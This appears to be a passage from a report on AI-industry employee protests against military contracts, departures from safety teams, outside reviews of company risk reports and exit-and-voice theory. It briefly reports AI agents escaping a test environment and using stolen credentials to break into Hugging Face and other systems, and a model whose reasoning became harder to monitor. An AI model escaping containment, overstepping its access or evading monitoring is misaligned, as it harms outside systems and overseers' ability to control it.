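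Widder and colleagues also found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged the employer's business. One company investigated thoroughly when an engineer reported a possible fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. Another engineer, who worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself, said it was "not really a concern you can raise". An objection to a military contract is usually closer to the payday lending case, because the company can satisfy it only by giving up a customer or changing the terms of sale. Some engineers also kept quiet because they needed the money or because their right to stay in the country depended on the job.

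No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI staff about military contracts. The closest recent evidence is a 2024 poll of 421 software developers by the research firm RIWI. Of those polled, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as a security tool for watching citizens, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). More than half also regretted the social effects of something they had worked on for their current employer. AI staff may think differently from developers in general.

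The older results may be a poor guide to opinion in 2026, because views inside a company can change within weeks. After Facebook left up a post in 2020 in which President Trump appeared to threaten protesters with violence, the share of employees expressing confidence in its leadership fell from 75% to 47%, as Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) note in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*. The contracts have changed too. Respondents to the CSET survey were most often put off by discomfort with how the Pentagon might use their work, and a contract that allows all lawful uses of a general-purpose model does not specify what those uses will be.

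### Why stated willingness to resign overstates resignations

Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed a technology which actions from a list they would take if their own organisation decided to work on it. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all researchers, chose "resign or threaten to resign".

The 31% figure does not show how many would leave, because the survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in one answer, and respondents could choose several actions without having to take any of them. The survey also described an employer that had decided to develop autonomous weapons, whereas most protesters at AI companies have objected to image analysis, cloud services or general-purpose models. Aiken and colleagues described less extreme projects, and resigning or threatening to resign was among the least popular responses. Far more people said they would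 ask to join the project (36%), do nothing (24%) or avoid working on it (20%).

Actual resignations have been much rarer, even among people who signed petitions. About 13 employees left Google over Maven, while some 4,600 signed the petition against it, or roughly three resignations for every thousand signatures. In 2026, four people are known to have left Google over its military contracts, compared with about a thousand signatures on the April letter.

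These counts miss people who left without giving their reasons. In *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things* (2019), the British think tank Doteveryone reported that 59% of people working in AI had worked on products they thought might harm society, and that 27% of that group had quit as a result. About 16% of the AI workers surveyed had therefore quit over such concerns, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The sample was small, and the harms included addictive products and job losses. The true rate of resignation over military work is therefore probably higher than the public cases suggest, but far below 31%.

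### Research that compares protests

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, attributed the early successes of AI staff partly to a strong shared culture and partly to their bargaining power. They had a lot of bargaining power, Belfield argued, because they were hard to replace, their products needed constant maintenance, and companies such as Google depended on public goodwill. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that stopped them from speaking publicly. Belfield quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had said in 2019 that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them. In 2026, some DeepMind researchers tried to use that power, but Google still signed with the Pentagon.

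Belfield also suggested that the government, company managers and employees each had a veto over military AI. This describes Maven fairly well, because it needed continuing work from Google's engineers. But in 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to models that already existed. Employees who objected had already done most of the work, and could only threaten to withhold their help with later versions.

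Boag and colleagues looked at many more protests, using the Collective Action in Tech archive. Its creators, who include Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, had searched news reports for words about employment near words such as "petition" and "strike". In separate work cited by Widder and colleagues, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan examined how technology workers justify their claim to a say in the ethics of AI.

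Boag and colleagues selected the archive's entries about ethics up to 2021 and identified 150 separate actions. Nearly half (73) were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none of these involved a majority of a company's workers. Some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, succeeded with the support of only 1% to 3% of staff. Boag and colleagues argue that companies then learned to put up with bad press until the protest faded.

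They also borrow the union organiser Jane McAlevey's principle that workers need more power to win a more expensive concession. In late 2016, 2,843 technology workers pledged not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States. Several large companies soon made similar promises, which cost them little because they had no such contract to lose. By contrast, hundreds of employees at the software company GitHub, supported by more than 700 outside developers, failed to end its contract with the US immigration authorities.

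A small group is sometimes enough if the whole business depends on its work. McAlevey's example is a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the production line. Boag and colleagues compare these workers with the nine Google engineers who refused to build a security tool during the Maven protest, although Google could probably have found others to build it. Boag and colleagues also point out that a software company keeps running when its engineers stop work, so the damage builds up slowly. The "research strikes" proposed by DeepMind's union would have the same weakness.

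The comparative work from 2025 focuses more on motives and potential than on results. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 American technology workers who had helped to organise their colleagues. It describes a workforce with less job security and few ways to hold employers to account over ethics. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) relies on Belfield's argument about scarce talent, which events in 2026 have since called into question.

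### The cases compared

The case histories above describe nine of the ten protests in the table. The other began on 27 February 2026, when unions and other groups representing staff at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft asked their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands for unrestricted use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). They wanted the refusal to extend to AI developers in which the companies invest. Amazon and Microsoft joined the Pentagon's agreements in May.

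The percentages are rough. Each is the number of signatures divided by total headcount, which makes Amazon's figure look especially low because most of its employees work in warehouses. Contract values are annual where the length of the contract is known.

| Protest | Staff involved | Contract value as share of company revenue | Rival suppliers | Outside publicity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
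| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 5% signed | Under 0.01% | Some, but the Pentagon preferred Google | Heavy, with support from academics | Google did not renew, and pledged not to build weapons |
| Amazon, face recognition and Palantir, 2018–2020 | Under 0.1% signed | Undisclosed | Several | Heavy, especially in June 2020 | Amazon suspended police use after two years but kept Palantir |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | About 0.1% signed | About 0.4%, if paid in one year | Few | Moderate | Microsoft kept the contract |
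| Clarifai, Project Maven, 2019 | Unknown; one public resignation | Undisclosed | Several | Little | Clarifai continued |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021–2024 | Under 0.1% signed the first letter | Under 0.1% | Several | Heavy in 2024 | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people |
| Google DeepMind, military customers, 2024 | About 5% of the division signed | Undisclosed | Several | None for three months | No known change |
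| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–2025 | Dozens pledged to refuse work | Undisclosed | Amazon and Google | Heavy from August 2025 | Microsoft withdrew some services |
| OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | About 100 signed | Undisclosed | xAI was willing | Heavy, with customers cancelling | OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms |
| Amazon and Microsoft, Pentagon, 2026 | Unknown | Undisclosed | Several | Little | Both companies signed |
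| Google, Pentagon, 2026 | 0.3% to 0.5% signed | Undisclosed | OpenAI and xAI had signed | Moderate | Google signed |

### Testing the explanations

Scarcity of staff does little by itself to explain whether protests succeed. DeepMind's researchers are among the hardest in the industry to replace, and the share who signed the 2024 letter was about the same as for Maven, yet they got almost nothing. Scarce employees have influence only if managers believe they might leave or stop work, and few have made that threat. Ordinary engineers may also be in a weaker position than in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that internal resistance had become harder as automation reduced the number of jobs in the industry.

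Contract size does not explain why some protests succeeded and others failed either. Google could easily afford to lose Maven, which brought in about $10 million a year when Alphabet's revenue was around $137 billion. But Nimbus was also worth less than 0.1% of Google's revenue, and Google kept it.

How much a company stood to lose in total by giving in better explains the outcomes. Google could let Maven expire without breaking a contract, and OpenAI could tighten its wording because the Pentagon agreed. Leaving Nimbus would have broken the terms of Google's contract, and refusing the Pentagon in 2026 could have led to the same treatment Anthropic received. But a concession tends to look minor once a company has made it. In 2018 Google's executives saw Maven as a route to a $10 billion cloud contract. If they had kept the work, that prospect would now seem to explain why the protest failed.

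Employees have sometimes argued that a contract breaks one of the company's own rules. Microsoft withdrew services on those grounds in 2025, but only after journalists supplied evidence that the campaigning employees did not have. DeepMind employees cited Google's AI Principles in 2024, and nine months later Google deleted the relevant part. In July 2019 a group of Amazon employees argued that Palantir was breaking Amazon's terms of service, according to Boag and colleagues, but Amazon kept Palantir as a customer. A stated rule seems to help mainly when a company already wants a way to justify a concession.

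Government pressure is probably the main difference between Google's decisions in 2018 and 2026. But protests at Microsoft and Clarifai failed in 2019 even though neither company faced a threat like the one Anthropic did, and OpenAI obtained better terms when the pressure was highest.

The most consistent pattern is that all four protests followed by a concession received a lot of outside publicity. In each case, academics, demonstrators, journalists or customers added pressure that employees could not have created alone. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises research that also credits the Maven result to workers and the media together, since employees leaked the project and then built on the coverage.

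Google's 2026 agreement attracted less attention than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan that this was disappointing because Google's terms appeared weaker. But publicity alone is not enough, since the arrests and dismissals over Nimbus made headlines without changing Google's position.

In all four cases, the company that made concessions went on selling to the same customer or similar ones, and none of the ten protests made a company give up military customers altogether.

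### The limits of ten cases

Ten cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially since several factors changed at once. For example, government pressure, the number of rival suppliers and Google's experience of protests all grew between 2018 and 2026, and any of them could explain much of the difference between Google's two decisions.

The cases are also a biased sample, because all of them became public. Some protests may have succeeded quietly when a manager dropped a bid after a few complaints. The drone contract that Alex Turner says Google stopped pursuing may be an example. Others must have failed quietly, when an employee complained to a manager and nothing happened. Nobody knows which is more common. The apparent effect of publicity is particularly hard to judge, because the comparison leaves out protests that received none.

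The archive that Boag and colleagues used has similar gaps. It relies mainly on English-language news, often lacks participant numbers, and lists individual actions without showing what each one contributed to a longer campaign.

The cases are also not independent, because four of the ten took place at Google, where managers and employees remembered the earlier protests. Companies can later reverse a concession, as Google did with its weapons pledge, so whether a protest counts as successful depends partly on when it is judged.

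## Personnel records: who has left AI safety teams, and what happened to the teams

Only one person known to have resigned over military contracts in 2026, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, is known to have worked on a safety team. Many more safety staff have left AI companies, either resigning because they feared catastrophic risks from AI or objected to commercial pressure, or losing their jobs in disputes. Their departures give some idea of what happens to a team afterwards, although most of the detailed records concern OpenAI.

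### How many objectors worked on safety

Turner spent more than two years on AI safety at DeepMind, according to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and pointed out that people who leave a leading AI company often go straight to another, usually for a large bonus. Since he had no new job, his resignation left the leading companies with one fewer safety researcher, at least for a time.

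The other named objectors did different work. Caitlin Kalinowski worked on robotics hardware at OpenAI. The company said she was not a researcher and did not lead the robotics division, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported that she planned to stay in the same field. Sofia Liguori worked on power grids, and René Mayrhofer worked on Android security.

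Andreas Kirsch called himself a "Senior Research Scientist" in an April post quoted by IBTimes UK. He argued on safety grounds that current models are too unreliable for classified work, but press accounts of his resignation do not describe him as a member of a safety team.

The evidence that Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, resigned in protest is weak. He moved to Anthropic within days of the Pentagon agreement, and Mint's *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* groups him with Kalinowski as a senior employee who left citing values and principles. But in his post, he praised Anthropic's people and its "research taste and values", and said he wanted to return to hands-on research.

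There may be other cases. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a BBC report that more DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave. Antena 3 mentions a Google employee who cited the company's military ties in a resignation letter posted internally in May, though this may have been Mayrhofer.

One confirmed case is not enough to show how resignations over military contracts affect safety teams, and departures for other reasons are an imperfect substitute. Someone who leaves because the team lacks staff or computing power is reacting to a decline that has already begun, so the departure cannot be the only cause of what happens to the team afterward. An employee who leaves over a military contract, by contrast, may think the safety team is doing well.

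### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. In December 2023 the team published its first results, on a method that might help people supervise such systems.

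The team's first known losses came in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from it to work on reasoning. The company accused both of leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he was really fired for warning the board about security.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. If so, OpenAI had withheld the resources before the two leaders resigned, and their resignations made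 this public.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work, research on making models do what people intend. He left for Anthropic three months later, in August. Lilian Weng, another leader of OpenAI's safety work, left in November. Both later joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research, and Sutskever founded the company Safe Superintelligence.

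Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI's governance staff in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, gave the best-known estimate of the overall loss. He told Fortune that August that about 30 people had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI and that about 16 remained. That is a much larger loss than the departure of two leaders, but the estimate is a former employee's recollection and may count people who moved to other work inside OpenAI.

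OpenAI has continued to publish safety research since the Superalignment team ended. It has released work on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, along with the tests it used, and it runs a blog about alignment. These publications don't show how well later staff replaced the team, because much of the newer work is on different questions. The team had been given four years but lasted less than one, and there is no way to tell whether it would have succeeded with the promised computing power.

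### Other closures at OpenAI

OpenAI has since closed or broken up several other teams concerned with safety. In October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned, it dissolved the team he led, AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and freer to publish. In February 2026, OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated mission of making AI benefit everyone.

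| Team | Change | Staff before and after | Who took over | Where the leaders went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Closed May 2024 | About 30 to 16, counting similar work across OpenAI | John Schulman, for three months | Anthropic and a new company |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Unknown | Other OpenAI teams | Independent policy research |
| Preparedness | Lost two heads, then split up by April 2025 | Unknown | Several teams under an internal committee | Other work at OpenAI |
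| Mission Alignment | Closed February 2026 | Six or seven to none | Other OpenAI teams | A new role at OpenAI |

A safety team can lose its leaders without anyone resigning from the company, as happened with OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI created the team in late 2023 to track catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning and did not announce the change. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a team building healthcare applications. The public found out from his LinkedIn page several weeks later.

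An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms, and had spread the preparedness work across several teams. The company said this would combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Spreading safety work around can bring it closer to the engineers who build the models, but it also leaves outsiders without a distinct team whose members they can count. In February 2026 OpenAI again appointed a head of preparedness, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

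Shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela, OpenAI released a second version of the team's main publication, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for dangerous abilities. The new version no longer treated persuasion as one of the main risks to track. It also allowed OpenAI to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Candela's move does not explain these changes, because he had helped prepare the document.

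### Resignations over AI risk in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported two resignations in one week of February that drew wide attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and said he might study poetry. His complaint was about the world's problems generally and the difficulty of acting on one's values. Zoë Hitzig, an economist whose work at OpenAI had included early safety policy, left over commercial pressure, specifically the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither resigned over the Pentagon's demands, although that dispute was under way at the time.

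On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at the company for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reported that he left the industry rather than join a competitor.

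Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, though many headlines described him as a safety researcher. He had moved to safety research only a week before he left, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), so his exit can have done little direct damage to Anthropic's safety work. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he worried about what it would do under greater pressure.

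Coxon may have had more effect on the public debate. Four days after his post, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, credits Coxon with tipping opinion among AI staff. Amodei was also responding to incidents that summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems, so Coxon was at most one of several causes.

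David Robinson, who had much more responsibility for safety, resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later. He had drafted the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major model launches. These reports are among the few documents from which outsiders can learn what the company's tests found. He published his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic, where he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

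Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. He wanted the company to hire such people, add layers of checks and plan more slowly. Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". His agreement makes it harder to dismiss Robinson as a disgruntled employee. It also suggests that many of the problems Robinson described existed while he was there, and that keeping him would not have solved them.

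### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the time Robinson left: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

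Korbak and Balesni also wanted to keep the reasoning a model writes out before it acts readable to people, because researchers use it to catch misbehaviour. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the reasoning of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. The two researchers had led an influential paper on the subject, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve such monitoring.

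The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak said the company told him, without details and only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" and said he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about monitoring.
- Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
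- Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's leaders. In it they denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, a technology news site (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to the letter, as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

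OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also cited a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the full statement, which also praises the three for their contributions and willingness to challenge ideas. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* quotes the company's assurance that it tolerates "good-faith mistakes".

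The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have real grounds to discipline someone and also be glad to lose a critic. OpenAI's silence is equally consistent with a serious breach it cannot discuss and with a weak case. The former employees have been more specific, but each could describe only what OpenAI had told them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes former colleagues who were sceptical of the company because of its record, including its dispute with Aschenbrenner. That record is a reason for suspicion but not evidence about these three people.

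The likely effects are clearer than the motives. OpenAI lost the employee who was METR's main contact just after committing to give outside safety assessors a permanent place in the company. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break that promise. In their letter they asked OpenAI to keep it, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI said it agreed with all of this and was finalising contracts with assessors. Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so in any case, and said a better test was whether OpenAI would give staff clear rules for working with outside organisations.

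The letter also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, safety work has lost more than three people, because safety staff are useful only if they report what they find. Fear is hard to measure from outside, and the three are not neutral witnesses, since the company has just dismissed them. But the prospect of dismissal weakens a common argument against protest resignations, that safety staff can do more good by staying and arguing, because Korbak and Balesni had stayed and argued before they were dismissed.

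### Retention and moves between companies

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published the best-known comparison of retention at AI companies in its 2025 *State of Talent* report. The report tracks careers through public data such as online professional profiles. Among staff hired at least two years earlier, 80% had stayed at least two years at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and about 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic.

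These figures cover staff of all kinds and predate the disputes of 2026. Online profiles can be out of date, and they do not show who resigned and who was dismissed. Anthropic was also smaller than its rivals and growing quickly, so it had more posts to fill and fewer people to lose. The comparison does not show that staff chose Anthropic because of its approach to safety, although that was probably one reason.

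If 67% of staff stay for two years, about 18% leave each year, assuming a constant rate. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people a year. Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 people left in well under two years, so ordinary turnover probably explains only part of the loss. One or two resignations a year from a team of that size would be fewer than expected, even if they were widely publicized.

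People also leave Google for other reasons, which makes it hard to detect any effect of military contracts on departures. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, described departures from the lab in June prominent enough to raise doubts about whether the company could stay at the forefront of AI. A rise in exits after April 2026 could reflect the Pentagon agreement, better offers elsewhere, or both. At OpenAI, Robinson was one of the longest-serving employees after only three and a half years, though this reflects rapid hiring as well as departures.

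Where safety staff go matters as much as how many leave. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, where they could continue similar research, so OpenAI's loss was partly a gain for safety work at a competitor. Scandinaro moved in the opposite direction in 2026. Sharma, Coxon and Turner did not go to competitors. If a researcher stops doing safety work altogether, the field loses that work unless someone equally good fills the post.

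### Departures the public does not see

Like the counts of resignations over military work, these records miss people who leave quietly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested shares of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Other restrictions remain, such as those in Liguori's contract with DeepMind.

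Journalists look for departing researchers who have a warning to give, so a researcher who moves for higher pay gets less coverage than one who says that AI may kill everyone. The publicly named cases therefore probably understate how many people have left safety teams and overstate the share who left on principle. It is also hard to tell who took over their work, because companies announce new team leaders but seldom say who, if anyone, continued a departing researcher's experiments.

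### What METR could see of Anthropic's safety work

It is hard to tell from outside whether a company's safety work has weakened, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. In these reports, Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR had access to some non-public material and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

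The review of 20 October dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR said its conclusions had not changed during the company's checks.

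Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a low rating depends on the limits of the models, a safety team could lose many of its people without any change in the rating.

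Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who compared only the reports published before and after a resignation would have missed this.

METR had much better access for its next review, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not how its safety teams were staffed. It received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, though this time METR could say when it did. The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the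 acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Some critics doubt that METR can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no payment for its reviews, but companies give it access to their models. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever it receives.

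Anthropic's August report also revealed a failure unrelated to any known resignation. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Sharma left the safeguards research team in February 2026, nine months after the gap began. If outsiders had discovered the gap that spring, they might easily have blamed it on his departure.

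## Theory and studies from other fields on losing key staff

General theory about leaving and complaining, and research on staff losses in other fields, suggest that a believable threat to resign has more influence than a resignation. They also suggest that the damage to safety work depends largely on what the people who leave do next.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a company, organisation or country gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them more likely to try voice first.

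Exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's examples included Nigeria's railways and American public schools. The customers and parents who cared most about quality went elsewhere. Their departure did not force an improvement, and it removed the people most likely to demand one, so voice was "fatally weakened". In a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, Hirschman wrote that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to create "some limited opportunities for exit" for uncomfortable critics. Letting objectors transfer to civilian projects can weaken voice in a similar way.

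*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later commentary on the theory, places the main difficulty between the extremes where leaving is easy for everyone and where it is impossible. An organisation must improve or lose its members if they can all leave easily, and members who cannot leave put all their effort into complaining. Between these extremes, enough critics leave to relieve the pressure on the organisation but too few to threaten it. Most AI companies are probably in this middle range, since researchers can easily find other jobs but few have left over military contracts.

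The possibility of exit can also strengthen a complaint. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turned Hirschman's framework into a formal model of citizens and governments, and its simplest version also fits an employee and a company. Suppose an employee wants a limit on a contract. The limit would raise the employee's payoff by 1 and lower the company's by 1. Complaining lowers the employee's payoff by *c*, the employee's best alternative job is worth *E* more to them than staying without the limit, and keeping the employee is worth *L* to the company.

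If the company ignores the complaint, the employee will leave only when *E* > 0. The company will therefore give way only if *E* > 0 and *L* > 1, meaning that it believes the threat and would lose more from the departure than from the concession. The employee will complain only if success is worth more than leaving at once (1 − *c* > *E*). Alex Turner relied on this logic at Google when he hoped Jeff Dean would threaten to leave, because Dean's *L* was far higher than an ordinary engineer's.

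In this simple version, employees never win the concession by actually resigning. They resign only when the company can spare them or they would rather leave anyway. But real companies do not know how many staff are ready to leave, so one resignation can make other employees' threats more believable.

Hirschman thought that people without an alternative could be powerful too. In a 1974 article reviewing responses to his book, he pointed to the Democrats' nomination of George McGovern for president in 1972. Activists on the party's left had no other party to join, so they fought especially hard inside it. Employees seem less likely to gain power this way, because a company can dismiss its activists.

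The same article gives a reason to prefer voice when nobody yet knows how to provide something well, as in Hirschman's example of day care for small children. AI safety also fits this description. A provider learns more from a detailed complaint than from a silent departure, which shows only that someone was unhappy. If dissatisfied people keep switching between equally poor providers, the providers may not notice even the unhappiness, because each gains newcomers as fast as it loses others. AI companies that exchange researchers with one another could miss discontent in the same way. A protest resignation avoids part of this problem because the person leaving gives reasons.

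### Who is left after objectors leave

If the people who object most leave first, a selection effect makes the remaining staff object less on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. For example, if eight people on a team of 20 oppose a military contract and four of them resign, opponents fall from 40% of the team to 25%. If the company then hires four people who knew about the contract and did not mind it, the share falls to 20%. The resignations would have to turn four of the remaining staff against the contract to restore the original number of opponents.

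Hirschman cited some evidence for this effect from Italy, where provinces with more emigration in the decade before the First World War had a weaker socialist vote and less worker militancy. But the provinces also differed in land ownership and farming, which influenced both emigration and politics. Hirschman also thought that Fidel Castro had allowed hundreds of thousands of Cubans to leave partly to avoid having to keep watching them.

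*Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), which has a stronger design, found the opposite in Sweden. The economists Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz compared places where severe frosts had set off emigration to the United States in the 1860s with places where they had not. More emigration led to more union membership, more strikes and higher welfare spending, probably because employers and local elites had to take complaints more seriously once workers could credibly leave.

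Hirschman also revised his view after the collapse of East Germany in 1989. The flight of thousands of people discredited the government and encouraged others to protest, and crowds chanting "We want out" gave way to crowds chanting "We are staying here". The government needed its population and could not ignore departures on that scale. Four resignations from a company of several thousand people are more likely to have the selection effect than to encourage protest as the East German departures did, unless colleagues have reason to expect many more.

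### A worked example: a team of 20 loses four

Whether resignations help or harm safety work overall depends on several quantities that nobody has measured for an AI company. The following example uses only illustrative inputs to show how these quantities interact.

Take a safety team of 20 people over two years, and count its output in person-months, each equal to one month's work by a typical member. Four typical members resign. Had they stayed, they would have produced 4 × 24 = 96 person-months of the team's 480. Three things can make up for the loss:

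- **Replacements.** The company hires four people who become effective after six months and then produce 80% as much as the leavers, or 4 × 0.8 × 18 = 57.6 person-months.
- **Work elsewhere.** The leavers' safety work in their new jobs averages 30% of what they did before, because some of them leave the field. That adds 4 × 0.3 × 24 = 28.8.
- **A change of policy.** There is a 5% chance that the resignations make the company adopt a better policy, worth as much as a fifth of the team's output over the two years. That adds 0.05 × 96 = 4.8.

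The company's own safety work falls by 38.4 person-months, or 8%. Worldwide, safety work falls slightly, by 4.8 person-months (57.6 + 28.8 + 4.8 − 96 = −4.8). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Less favourable | More favourable | Value at which the net effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements' output, compared with leavers' | 80% | 50%: −26.4 | 100%: +9.6 | 87% |
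| Months before replacements are effective | 6 | 12: −24.0 | 3: +4.8 | 4.5 |
| Leavers' safety output elsewhere | 30% | 0%: −33.6 | 100%: +62.4 | 35% |
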